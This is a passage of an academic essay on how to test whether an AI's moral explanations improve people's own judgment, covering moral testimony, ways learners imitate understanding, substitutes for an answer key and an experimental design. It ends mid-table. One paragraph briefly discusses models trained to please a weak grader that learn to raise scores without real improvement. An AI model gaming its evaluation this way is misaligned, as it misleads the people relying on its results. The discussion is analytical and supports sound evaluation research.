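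Hills is pessimistic mainly about taking someone's word on moral questions. She doesn't object to advice that people assess for themselves or to talking a problem through, because both exercise understanding. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that results in first-hand knowledge. An AI could teach either way. It could tell the learner that the doctor's lie was wrong because the patient lost the chance to make decisions, or it could ask her whether her view would change if the patient had only a day to live, and then discuss her answer. A fair test of AI teaching should allow this discussion, since a learner who only reads explanations gets no practice.

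Hearing the AI's verdict before thinking about the case doesn't necessarily prevent understanding. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony alone gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but questions whether people would understand more by ignoring a reliable source.

Sliwa is more optimistic that words can convey moral understanding, because she thinks Eleanor just knows less than Mary. Mary knows about the animals' crowded stalls, unsuitable feed, early separation from their mothers and terror on the way to slaughter, while Eleanor knows only that their treatment is "cruel". Over several weeks of conversation, Mary could tell Eleanor enough for her to understand too. Sliwa thinks working out the conclusion oneself matters less than knowing the facts. In her example, Yasmin infers from a half-remembered documentary that eating meat is wrong, but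 still understands little because she knows few of the facts.

Another of Sliwa's characters, Samir, has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and doesn't know whether to say so. He sees that honesty might protect his friend but might also end the friendship, and he can't tell which matters more. Someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being matters more, and Sliwa thinks he then understands why he should speak. If so, an AI could sometimes help people understand how much a reason matters just by telling them, and learners may find this harder to grasp than the reason itself. But the example covers only one decision, and Samir might need help again if another friend asked him about a less worrying boyfriend.

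Croce objects that no amount of information guarantees a grasp of how the reason supports the verdict. An ethics scholar might tell a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. However much detail she adds, he may still not see how anyone can steal a thing that its owner still has. But if he already has the idea of intellectual property, one sentence may be enough. Drawing on the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, Croce concludes that the speaker supplies information, but the listener has to grasp the connection. In easy cases the listener does this just by understanding the words. A good explainer therefore fits the explanation to what the listener already knows, which a chatbot can try to do for each learner.

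Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2019) develops the idea that a listener's earlier thinking contributes to the understanding they gain from testimony. In one example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures and can say why. When he orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, his sister tells him that cuttlefish are really smart. He combines this fact with reasons he already has, and at once understands why he shouldn't eat them. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative. In another example, Sarah knows that it is wrong to hit her sister because it hurts. When she hits her brother, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong, and Sarah can see why. Boyd wants to show that testimony can be the source of understanding, in the sense that it helps justify the understanding as well as causing it. The teaching test would not depend on whether he is right, because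 a learner's judgment improves either way.

Boyd also sees a limit, which is that what Sarah knows about hitting is too far removed from lying for someone to make her understand, in the same quick way, why she shouldn't lie to her brother. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of the teaching test. If an AI judged better than people because it saw reasons they had missed, it would have the most to teach them about the reasons least connected to anything they already understood. The doctor's lie is easier to explain, because most adults have been angry at some time that someone decided something for them, and the AI can start from there.

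In a 1999 passage that Hills quotes, the philosopher Karen Jones described Peter, a man committed to opposing sexism and racism. He could recognize egregious examples, and sometimes he could see that a subtler one was sexist when someone explained the reasons, but he was bad at judging new cases that were not obvious. Jones thought he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why. Whether people should defer to an AI in that way is a separate question. Peter's case shows the risk of measuring too early in the teaching test. During the lesson he would follow many of the explanations, sincerely agree with them, and perhaps say that he understood, but he would then miss the same wrong in a held-out case.

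Peter might only have needed more practice. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) compares learning to apply a moral concept to learning to read X-rays. A trainee has to see many X-rays before she can tell the white blotches that indicate disease from those that don't. In doubtful cases she asks an experienced colleague, and relying on those answers helps her improve. If people learn moral concepts the same way, two or three taught cases may be too few for Peter, however good the explanations, while 50 might change what he sees in a case.

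A learner can also understand a reason in one part of life and fail to recognize it in another. Jones and Schroeter suspect that moral competence is a patchwork. Someone with long experience of judging what is just in public life may be poor at recognizing injustice in a family. A learner who understood why the doctor's lie was wrong could also fail a case about pensions because she doesn't know how pensions work. So a wrong answer on a far case doesn't prove that the learner was only imitating understanding, and experimenters should either choose settings their learners know or explain the necessary facts.

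### What an imitator might pick up

Suppose an AI has discussed three cases with a learner. In each, a doctor or nurse told a patient a comforting lie, and the AI called the lie wrong because it took away decisions that belonged to the patient. The cases share this reason, but they also share a hospital setting, an illness, a lie and a verdict. The learner could pick up any of these instead of the reason.

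The simplest way to imitate understanding is to remember the verdicts. A learner who knows only that those three people acted wrongly has nothing to apply to a new case, so she relies on her own judgment and does about as well as she would have before the lesson. She may already have judged such cases quite well, so her good answers are no evidence that the AI taught her anything.

Another learner follows a surface cue, a feature that appeared alongside the reason in the taught cases but was not the reason. For example, she may have learned that "lying is wrong", or become suspicious of doctors.

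A slogan is closer to the reason than a cue is. A learner may learn the sentence "people should make their own decisions" and apply it wherever the words fit. She will often be right and sound as if she understands. But she has no sense of which decisions matter or whose they are, so she might condemn a father who has his six-year-old vaccinated against the child's wishes.

Learners can also adopt the AI's general leaning without understanding any particular reason. After hearing three condemnations, a learner may conclude that the AI is strict and become stricter herself. This can raise her score if most of the held-out cases describe wrong acts. If 15 of 20 do, she can get 15 right by condemning everything, as many as the successful learners got in the earlier example of a pass. If ten of the acts were wrong and ten were permitted, she would get only ten right this way.

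Repeating the AI's wording mostly affects learners' explanations. A learner may condemn a banker because she dislikes bankers, then write that the banker took from his client "a decision that only she could make". A marker who compares her answer with the AI's would give her full marks. Asking her what change to the case would make the act permissible would reveal more, because the borrowed phrase doesn't contain the answer.

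### The doctor's lie in other settings

Two held-out cases distinguish several of these learners. In one, a man tells his wife that they are having a quiet dinner at his brother's house on Saturday, when in fact thirty of her friends will be there for a surprise birthday party. He has lied to her, but he hasn't taken away the kind of decision the dying patient lost. She learns the truth within hours, she loves parties, and nothing important in her life depended on knowing earlier.

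In the other case, a financial adviser sends a client her yearly pension statement. Every figure in it is accurate, and he tells her no lies. But he leaves out that the annual charge will soon rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, an extra £2,000 a year on her £200,000, and that she can move the money without a penalty only until the end of the month. She finds out after the deadline has passed.

The surprise party is permissible, and the adviser's silence is wrong. The table lists the verdicts we would expect from people who learned different things from the lesson.

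| What the learner took from the lesson | Surprise party | Adviser's silence |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts on the three taught cases | Whatever she would have said before | Whatever she would have said before |
| "Lying is wrong" | Wrong (incorrect) | Permissible (incorrect) |
| "People should make their own decisions" | Wrong, because he planned her evening for her (incorrect) | Wrong (correct) |
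| The AI's strictness | Wrong (incorrect) | Wrong (correct) |
| The AI's wording | Whatever she would have said before, in the AI's words | Whatever she would have said before, in the AI's words |
| The reason the doctor's lie was wrong | Permissible (correct) | Wrong (correct) |

The learner who absorbed "lying is wrong" gets both cases wrong, and the one who understood the reason gets both right. The strict learner gives the same verdicts as the one who absorbed the slogan, so telling them apart would take another case. For example, suppose a man takes the last seat on a train from a pregnant woman. The strict learner would condemn him, but "lying is wrong" gives no clear answer.

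Most adults would judge the party and adviser cases correctly without a lesson, and so would learners who remembered only verdicts or wording. The two cases are therefore useful for detecting a bad lesson, but correct answers to them are little evidence that a lesson was good. Experimenters need harder cases to find out whether the AI improved anyone's judgment.

A learner can also reach the right verdict on the adviser just because his silence costs the client money. To check for this, the experimenter could change the case so that the adviser keeps quiet because he sincerely and correctly believes the client is better off staying. A learner who considered only the money would no longer object, but one who understood why the doctor's lie was wrong still would, since the doctor also meant well. The party case needs a similar check, because a learner may have merely decided that lies about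 parties are harmless. Suppose the wife was planning to spend that weekend with her dying father, and her husband told her that her father was too tired for visitors. This lie is wrong because it does take a decision from her.

A cleverer imitator could pass nearly all of this. Suppose she has worked out the rule that professionals must not keep important facts from the people they serve. The rule fits the three taught cases, the lawyer and both versions of the adviser, and it does not apply to the husband. She would also pass a new case that looks like a hard test. A school counsellor doesn't tell a pupil about a scholarship abroad until the deadline has passed, because she thinks he would be happier near home. The case involves no hospital, illness or lie, and nobody takes any money. The imitator correctly condemns the counsellor and can give a respectable explanation.

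Her rule gives the wrong answer when facts stay hidden but no one loses the chance to decide. Suppose a patient tells her doctor at their first meeting that she never wants to know how long she has left, and the doctor respects this. He breaks the rule, but the reason supports what he did because not knowing was the patient's own decision. The rule also doesn't cover cases where someone loses the chance to decide although nothing is hidden and no professional is involved, as when parents openly turn down a university place on behalf of their adult daughter.

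The imitator could repair her rule by adding an exception for people who ask not to know, and then another for the next case she gets wrong. With enough exceptions, the rule might give the right verdict in almost every case, and it would become hard to say what she still lacked. A reasonable test is whether she can work out a new exception before anyone tells her. If she can, she is probably using the reason, but if the AI has to tell her about each exception, she is still imitating it.

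Another learner could imitate understanding without using a rule. After many hours of conversation with the AI, she can predict what it would say, and she gives that as her verdict. Sliwa thinks Julie's friends can find the right thing to do in much the same way, by imagining how Julie would handle the situation. This learner would get every case right that the AI would, including the one about the patient who did not want to know. To detect her imitation, the experimenters would need cases with a settled answer that the AI gets wrong, where she would repeat its mistake.

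## What better judgment means without an answer key

The surprise party and the adviser's silence are easy to mark because hardly anyone would dispute the verdicts. For harder cases, experimenters need another way to tell whether learners have improved, and they can't use agreement with the AI as the measure. Researchers who evaluate AI systems face the same problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. They argue that no such standard is ground truth outside extreme cases.

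Experimenters could use at least five substitutes for an answer key. With each one, the AI's contribution is the difference in scores between people who learned from the AI and a comparison group. All five can go wrong, but in different ways, so if an AI does well on several of them, flaws in the measures are a less likely explanation.

### Accuracy on settled cases

The most direct substitute for an answer key is the share of settled cases a learner judges correctly, using cases that the experimenters kept out of the lesson.

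Experimenters could find such cases using the measure of controversy that Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) use in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. The researchers collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They measure controversy by the share of verdicts on the less popular side, which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.5 for an even split. A cut-off of 0.05 would admit only cases where at most one person in twenty dissents. But Reddit users may agree just because they are alike, so a case should count as settled only if dissent stays low across different groups, such as religious and secular people, and people who care most about consequences and people who care most about duties.

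Measuring accuracy on settled cases reveals when an AI is persuasive but badly wrong, because people who learn from it would start to get ordinary cases wrong. It is less useful for identifying an excellent AI. If the comparison group already judges 19 of 20 cases correctly, better explanations can improve the score by at most one case.

A false principle can also pass a test made up of settled cases. Suppose the AI teaches that a competent adult's decision about her own life should always be followed. A learner who accepts this will be right about the doctor, the lawyer and the adviser. She then considers a man who wrote ten years ago that he would refuse antibiotics if he ever stopped recognizing his children. He now has dementia and doesn't recognize them, but he enjoys his lunch and his garden, and he has pneumonia. Her principle implies that his doctors should let him die. Careful people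 disagree about that, so the test can't include his case, and she could score 100% even if her principle is badly wrong about him.

### Consistency on matched pairs

Experimenters can learn something about a learner's judgment without knowing any correct verdicts. They change one feature of a case and see whether her verdict changes. If the feature is irrelevant, such as whether the financial adviser is called Martin or Maria, it shouldn't. If the feature is relevant enough to reverse the verdict, it should. For example, the client might have told the adviser in writing that she never wanted to hear about charges. Each kind of pair gives a proportion:

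stability = irrelevant-change pairs with the same verdict ÷ all irrelevant-change pairs

sensitivity = relevant-change pairs with different verdicts ÷ all relevant-change pairs

Suppose there are ten pairs of each kind. A judge who calls every act wrong gives the same verdict within all twenty pairs. He scores 10/10 on stability but 0/10 on sensitivity, so reporting stability alone would make him look perfect.

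| Judge | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every act wrong | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each case | About 50% | About 50% |
| Gets every verdict right | 100% | 100% |
| Gets every verdict backwards | 100% | 100% |

Tests of AI have the same problem. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material such as an unrelated emotional story. The lists made with and without distractions had average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means the same content, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would score perfectly.

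Matched pairs are good at revealing favouritism and carelessness. A learner who excuses Maria but not Martin shows one of these faults, whatever the correct verdict on the adviser is. The method can also test how learners respond to differences of degree. Lazar describes testing models on "ladders" of seven statements that differ only in the amount of something that matters. In a version for people, the adviser's silence might cost the client £20 a year, then £200, then £2,000. A learner who found the silence less serious as the loss grew would be incoherent.

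The last row of the table shows that the method fails when someone is consistent but wrong. Nobody gets every verdict backwards, but people do apply bad principles reliably. An inquisitor who condemned heretics whatever their trade, and spared anyone who recanted, would have scored 100% on both measures if his colleagues had chosen the pairs. Choosing pairs requires a view about which features matter, so experimenters should use only features whose relevance or irrelevance is settled.

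Moral judgments can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels, on the theory that better arguments would lead to better judgments. The model also served as the judge of its own arguments. After training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable, one of the few moral tasks with a clear answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' one-sided framing of their problems slightly more often. Human learners who study an AI's confident explanations could likewise become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

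### A panel that never saw the AI

For cases too hard to count as settled, experimenters could ask for verdicts from a panel of people who have never seen the AI's explanations. The learner's score is the share of cases on which her verdict matches the panel's majority. To interpret that score, the experimenters also need to know how often each panellist matches the majority of the others. If that rate averages 80%, a learner who scores 80% agrees with the panel as often as its members do on average.

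A panel catches opinions peculiar to the AI, including on questions where careful people differ somewhat. But learners must not find out how the panel voted. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 2,159 people judged disputes twice. Among those who saw nothing about other people's views in between, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed the verdict or became less confident. Among those who saw how Reddit users had split, but none of their arguments, 15.9% of judgments weakened.

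The panellists must not consult an AI either, which is harder to prevent than it used to be. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite a study in which people used a language model to help with up to 45% of the answers they submitted to an online survey. If anyone could join the panel from home, researchers might end up measuring agreement with the AI, so panellists should probably give their verdicts in a supervised room.

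The philosopher John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, offers a way to choose the members. He describes "competent moral judges", who have four characteristics:

1. They are at least normally intelligent.
2. They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case.
3. They are reasonable. They follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when someone offers a new reason, and try to allow for their own prejudices.
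4. They have sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. They can imagine what something means to the people who want it, and they weigh each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

The list includes nothing about the judges' views on particular cases. Rawls wanted to test moral principles by whether they fit competent judges' verdicts, so it would have been circular to choose judges who already accepted the principles. Experimenters have the same reason not to pick panellists whose opinions they find sensible, because their own views would then determine which answers counted as correct.

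Rawls does not ask for brilliance or training in philosophy either, and some evidence supports him. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had 586 people compare analyses of 12 new cases. The professional philosophers' analyses were rated no higher than lay people's on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. Ratings have weaknesses, and the researchers had picked the best answers from each group, but the results give no reason to fill a panel with philosophers.

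Rawls also counts a judgment only if the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, has looked into the facts and heard from everyone concerned, and feels certain. He excludes hypothetical cases because he wants judgments about familiar problems that people have had a chance to reflect on. A panel on his model would therefore judge real disputes, such as complaints against financial advisers.

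His most restrictive condition is that competent judges must generally reach the same verdict on similar cases. If a third of them say one thing, a third say the opposite and the rest don't know, he counts none of their judgments. That is sensible if the aim is to collect reliable judgments, but it means the panel can't offer a verdict on the cases where people most want help.

Experimenters could accept a bare majority instead, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments may be inconsistent. Suppose three panellists agree that the adviser acted wrongly if and only if his client had a right to be told and his silence deprived her of a real choice. One panellist accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Two of the three accept each condition,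 yet only one thinks he acted wrongly. The panel's answer therefore depends on whether the experimenters ask about the conditions or the verdict.

A panel is no help when all its members share a blind spot. In England in 1750, a wife's savings belonged to her husband, and a panel of conscientious, well-informed men would probably have seen nothing wrong with a husband who spent them without asking her. An AI that taught learners that this was wrong would have lowered their scores. Rawls could reply that these men lacked sympathetic knowledge of what wives wanted, and so were not competent judges. That seems right, but few people choosing a panel in 1750 would have noticed that the men lacked this knowledge.

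### Noticing what matters

Experimenters can also ignore the verdict and score what the learner noticed. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. They weighted each criterion from 3 (critically important) to −3 (a critical flaw).

A similar list for the adviser's case might have five items. Learners would get 3 points for noticing that the client lost her chance to move the money, 2 for noticing the extra cost of £2,000 a year, 2 for asking whether the adviser gains if she stays, and 1 for noticing her trust in him. They would get another 2 for avoiding the mistake of thinking that an accurate statement clears him. A learner who mentions the lost chance and the cost, and avoids the mistake, would score 7 out of 10, whether or not they condemn the adviser.

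This method would give credit to someone like the journalist Anna, who saw the reasons on both sides and then decided wrongly. Evidence from *MoReBench* suggests that it can separate reasoning from verdicts. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets got nearly identical average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, while arguments that experts had deliberately made worse scored differently.

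*MoReBench*, *Beyond Verdicts* and Lazar's account of normative competence are all about AI systems. Normative competence is Lazar's term for the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons. He distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. To reason well about a single case, someone has to pick out the relevant features, connect them with reasons, and build a sound argument for a sensible conclusion. The standard of reasonableness in *Beyond Verdicts* also covers consistency across similar cases and whether the judge's mistakes are reasonable.

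Little of this applies only to machines. Snoswell and colleagues say they want AI to have the kind of competence that people seek from one another. *Discerning What Matters* has already tested lay people and philosophers by asking which features of a case matter, how much, why, what overall judgment they support, and what further information would help. The last question is worth borrowing. Only 3 of the 69 surveyed papers tested whether models can identify when more information is needed. A learner who asks whether the adviser's client had said she didn't want to hear about charges may well understand the case better than one who immediately condemns the adviser.

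These methods would need some changes before being used on people. Unlike a model, a person can't judge one version of a matched pair without remembering the other, so experimenters would have to leave days between the versions or give them to different people. Listing considerations may also make people notice more than they otherwise would, so they should give their verdicts first. The methods mostly measure analytical competence, so a high score isn't evidence that people will behave better. Psychologists have a related test, the Defining Issues Test, which asks people how much various considerations matter.

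Checklists have weaknesses too. Longer answers satisfy more criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a score adjusted for length. Experimenters would need a similar adjustment, because learners may pick up the AI's habit of mentioning everything. A checklist may also leave out something important, which is a worse problem. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had 11 models write criteria for the same dilemmas. On 100 of them, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about how general the criteria should be. When they corrected this, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

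Not every extra consideration is a good one, but the result matters for the teaching test. If an AI judged better than people because it considered a reason they had missed, the people it taught would mention that reason and get no points, because it wouldn't be on the markers' list. To address this, markers could read the unlisted considerations without knowing which group wrote them and decide which were relevant.

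Some learners would score well on a checklist of moral considerations and still judge badly. After a few lessons, someone might consider harm, trust, fairness and personal choice in every case she reads. She would mention that a husband planning a surprise party is deceiving his wife, that the wife may be embarrassed, and that her friends will enjoy it. She would get nearly all the points but wrongly conclude that he should cancel the party.

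### Standing by a verdict after hearing the other side

A learner can also reassess her own verdicts later, once the effect of the explanations has had time to wear off. Suppose she judged 20 held-out cases before the lesson and again afterwards, and changed her mind about 8. A month later she reads the best available argument against each new verdict, written by someone who believes it. If she stands by 6 of the 8, her score is 75%. Someone in the comparison group might change only 3 verdicts and stand by 1.

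The experimenters should count only the changed verdicts, because most people would stand by most of their other verdicts anyway. They should also hide how many people hold the opposing view, since the Reddit experiment found that people respond to the numbers alone.

This method detects changes of mind that depended on hearing one side from an eloquent speaker. Using it also respects the learner, since no outside authority decides whether she has improved. Similarly, one of Rawls's tests for a principle is whether competent judges come to accept it after criticizing it freely and discussing it openly.

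The method can't distinguish sound judgment from stubbornness. An AI might teach that anyone who defends financial advisers is probably paid by the industry. A learner who believed this would dismiss every argument for the adviser and stand by all her verdicts. She would score 100% even though the lesson had made her a worse judge. Checking whether she can state the opposing argument fairly would help expose this.

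### Whether gains on settled cases carry over

Accuracy on settled cases is the closest substitute for an answer key, but those are the cases where people need the least help. People might well consult an AI about the man with dementia, but not about whether to rob a passerby, and a gain on settled cases may not carry over to a case like his.

Getting better at settled cases may not make someone better at contested ones. In most settled cases, one consideration clearly outweighs the rest, so a learner does well if she notices it. In contested cases, people have often noticed all the same considerations but disagree about how much each one counts. An AI could be very good at helping people notice considerations and still have nothing useful to teach about weighing them. Language models show a similar gap. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), earlier studies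 found that models match people's preferences when cases are fairly clear, but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones.

One reply is that a case can be settled for specialists and still be hard for learners. Clinical ethicists largely agree that a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but many people struggle when they first meet such a case. AI researchers use a similar approach called sandwiching, in which they test a method on tasks where someone more expert can still check the results. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) name moral philosophy as a field where checking is hard. They used a strong model as the expert while they trained weaker ones to write stories and research plans.

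They also found that when they trained a model to please a weak grader, the expert's scores for its work rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. If developers trained an AI to raise learners' scores on settled cases, its explanations might likewise get better for a while and then worse, as it found ways to raise scores without improving judgment. Specialists in ethics may agree because they had the same teachers, so they should come from traditions that usually disagree.

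Another reply is to use cases that were once contested and are now settled. The Inquisition justified persecuting heretics on the grounds that they increased the number of the damned. Rawls argues that this persecution was unjust because it sacrificed people's interests to a belief without adequate evidence, though many educated people once thought otherwise. If an AI's explanations lead learners to the now accepted answers on such questions, that is some evidence that they would also help with questions that divide people today.

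Learners already know how these disputes ended, so experimenters would have to disguise them, for example by inventing a town whose council jails people for spreading a belief that it thinks will bring disaster. The AI has also been trained on what people wrote afterwards, so a fairer test would use a model trained only on texts written before the dispute ended. Even then, settled disputes may be the easier kind. The inquisitors relied on a claim about the afterlife that they could not support, and once people rejected it, little was left of the case for persecution. The disagreement about the man with dementia might remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

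Experimenters could also test whether the gain shrinks as cases get harder by grouping cases by the share of people who dissent, up to perhaps 20%, and treating the majority verdict as correct. If the AI improved accuracy by 3 percentage points on the easiest cases, 6 on harder ones and 9 on the hardest, they could reasonably expect some benefit on fully contested cases. Gains of 9, 3 and 0 would not support that expectation. This is extrapolation, and the majority is more likely to be mistaken on the harder cases, but it is better than assuming that a single average applies to all cases.

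### What "better" would mean to different philosophers

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgment correct, and so about what these methods measure. Realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For them, a better judge reaches true verdicts more often. All five methods provide only indirect evidence of that, since a whole panel of competent judges, for example, could be wrong.

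Constructivists think that a moral claim is correct if a suitable process of reasoning would support it. On this view, the verdicts that competent judges would reach after full discussion are part of what makes something right, as well as evidence that it is. Rawls came close to this view in 1951, when he said that the objectivity of moral judgments depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing them, not on whether special moral entities exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* says that Rawls had learned as a student to avoid metaphysical controversies where possible. A realist could also use Rawls's panel of judges, as long as she treated its verdicts as fallible.

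Relativists think that moral claims are correct only relative to the standards of a society or a person. They can still say that someone judges better if she applies her society's standards more carefully, but the panel would have to come from that society. The philosopher Peter Singer accused Rawls of relativism. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls by pointing out that he relies only on judgments that competent judges share. But O'Neil allows that conflicting sets of judgments might be equally valid for different societies.

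Suppose learners taught by an AI condemn a practice that the panel accepts, and still condemn it a month later after hearing the best defence of it. A realist would say either the learners or the panel must be mistaken, and that the scores don't show which. A constructivist would give the panel the AI's reasons and see whether its members changed their minds. A relativist would first ask whether the learners and the panel belong to the same society.

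## An experiment to tell understanding from imitation

Once experimenters have a standard for marking learners' verdicts, they still have to find out whether learners meet it through understanding or imitation. Computer scientists have already built much of an experiment that could do this, though they built it to test whether explanations help people predict what an AI model will do.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

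In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) treat an explanation as something a teacher gives a student to help the student predict the teacher's decisions. Their example is a graduate admissions committee. A future applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then predicts its decisions on applications he hasn't seen. If he predicts better after also reading the committee's reasons, the reasons were useful. A remark such as "We received far too many applications" would not help him, because it doesn't explain how the committee chose.

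They call their measure simulation accuracy:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

Here x is a new case, f_S(x) is the student's answer and f_T(x) is the teacher's. The bracketed term is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and E_x is the average over new cases. An applicant who predicts 15 of 20 decisions correctly has a simulation accuracy of 0.75. The value of the explanations is the simulation accuracy of students who studied them minus that of students who saw only the decisions.

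Students don't see explanations during the test, because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a program could highlight the first word of every film review it considers positive and the second word of every review it considers negative. These highlights explain nothing, but a student who saw them during the test could get every answer from them. When Pruthi and colleagues gave students trivial explanations of this sort only during training, the students did no better than those who got none.

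Most of their students were language models, which can study far more examples than people can. In one experiment the teachers were human experts, who had marked the passages that supported their opinion of a film. After 600 reviews, a student that also learned from the marked passages matched the experts on 81.5% of new reviews, compared with 75.5% for one that did not. After 1,200 reviews, the lead shrank from 6 points to 2.9. If people are similar, explanations should matter most to those who study only a few cases, such as someone who discusses a dozen moral questions with a chatbot.

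Simulation accuracy is a good measure for an applicant who wants to predict the committee, but it doesn't depend on whether the committee is right. If the committee unfairly rejects everyone from a certain town, a student gets full marks for rejecting them too. When an AI explains its moral judgments, simulation accuracy is the rate at which students agree with the AI. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained a program to adjust its explanations until student models matched the teacher as closely as possible, and these students matched it better than students who learned from standard explanations. This is useful for understanding a film-review classifier, but an AI trained this way on moral cases would become better at spreading all its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

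The teaching test can keep the rest of this design and replace the teacher's answers with a standard s that the experimenters fix independently:

A(f_S, s) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = s(x)}]

This is accuracy, and s(x) is the verdict of the standard on case x, such as the agreed answer to a settled case.

Some computer scientists already measure explanations this way for problems with known answers. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Donald Michie proposed in 1988 to call a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it could communicate what it had learned so that people performed better than they would by studying the data alone. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) measure the benefit as the average performance on new problems of people who studied the machine's explanations, minus that of people who studied examples with their answers. In the first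 successful demonstration, by Muggleton and colleagues in 2018, people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition found by a program to new cases. So a machine's explanation can improve people's unaided judgment, at least when the concept has an exact definition.

### Explanations that did not help

Attempts to show that explanations help people predict a model have mostly disappointed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so participants could not rely much on their own judgment. They studied 20 reviews and were tested on 10 others, and they could edit a review to see how the model's answer changed. Some groups also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the model. No kind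 of highlighting reliably improved their predictions. With the more complex of two models, people without explanations correctly predicted 57.1% of its answers, compared with 55.7% to 60.5% for the groups with explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a small study with 30 people. Those who had seen randomly chosen highlights correctly predicted 75% of a model's answers, and those who had seen real explanations predicted 68% or 69%. Results varied so much from person to person that the differences could easily be due to chance.

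Even a nearly ideal explanation may not help. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested an invented "oracle" explanation that followed simple rules and pointed strongly to the right answer. Participants judged which of two image-recognition models would do better on a given picture. They were right 67.8% of the time without explanations, 72.2% after studying examples with the oracle, and 75.6% if they could also see the oracle during the test. With so few participants, none of these differences was statistically significant.

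These studies show that a clear and relevant explanation can leave people's performance about where it was, so we can't assume that an AI's moral explanations work because they read well. But the studies don't show that moral explanations will fail. Learning that a model associates the word "family" with fake reviews only teaches someone a quirk, whereas a moral explanation can point to something the person probably cares about already, such as a patient losing decisions that were hers to make.

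The type of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared several types by having a language model predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. The table shows how much each type raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| What the predictor read | Gain over no explanation |
|---|---|
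| The step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | About 2 |
| The most influential single word or phrase | About 0 |

The predictor was a machine, and people might benefit from different things, but the results suggest that experimenters should test an AI's step-by-step reasoning as well as its polished justifications. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict what a different model would do. For one of the models, the gain fell from 24 points to an average of 18, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage and only some from information about the model. That is encouraging for the teaching test, because learners there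 need to learn about the cases, not the AI.

People may feel they have learned much more than they have. In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on a question. When they could also read its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Experimenters should therefore record learners' confidence but never count it as learning.

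### The experiment step by step

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters collect the cases and fix the standard's verdict on each. About half the acts should be wrong and the rest permissible, so a learner gains nothing by becoming stricter. The experiment then has six steps.

1. Each participant judges 20 cases alone, which gives a baseline.
2. The experimenters assign participants at random to one of six groups.
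3. Every group spends the same time on the same 12 taught cases, with a different kind of help.
4. The experimenters take away the AI, its texts and any notes.
5. Participants judge 40 held-out cases alone. Half of these are near and half are far.
6. Several weeks later, participants judge another 40 new cases.

The groups differ only in what they read during the lesson. Here is the core of what each group would read about the doctor who told a dying patient a reassuring lie. The full texts would be longer, and the last four would be equal in length.

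| Group | What participants read after the case |
|---|---|
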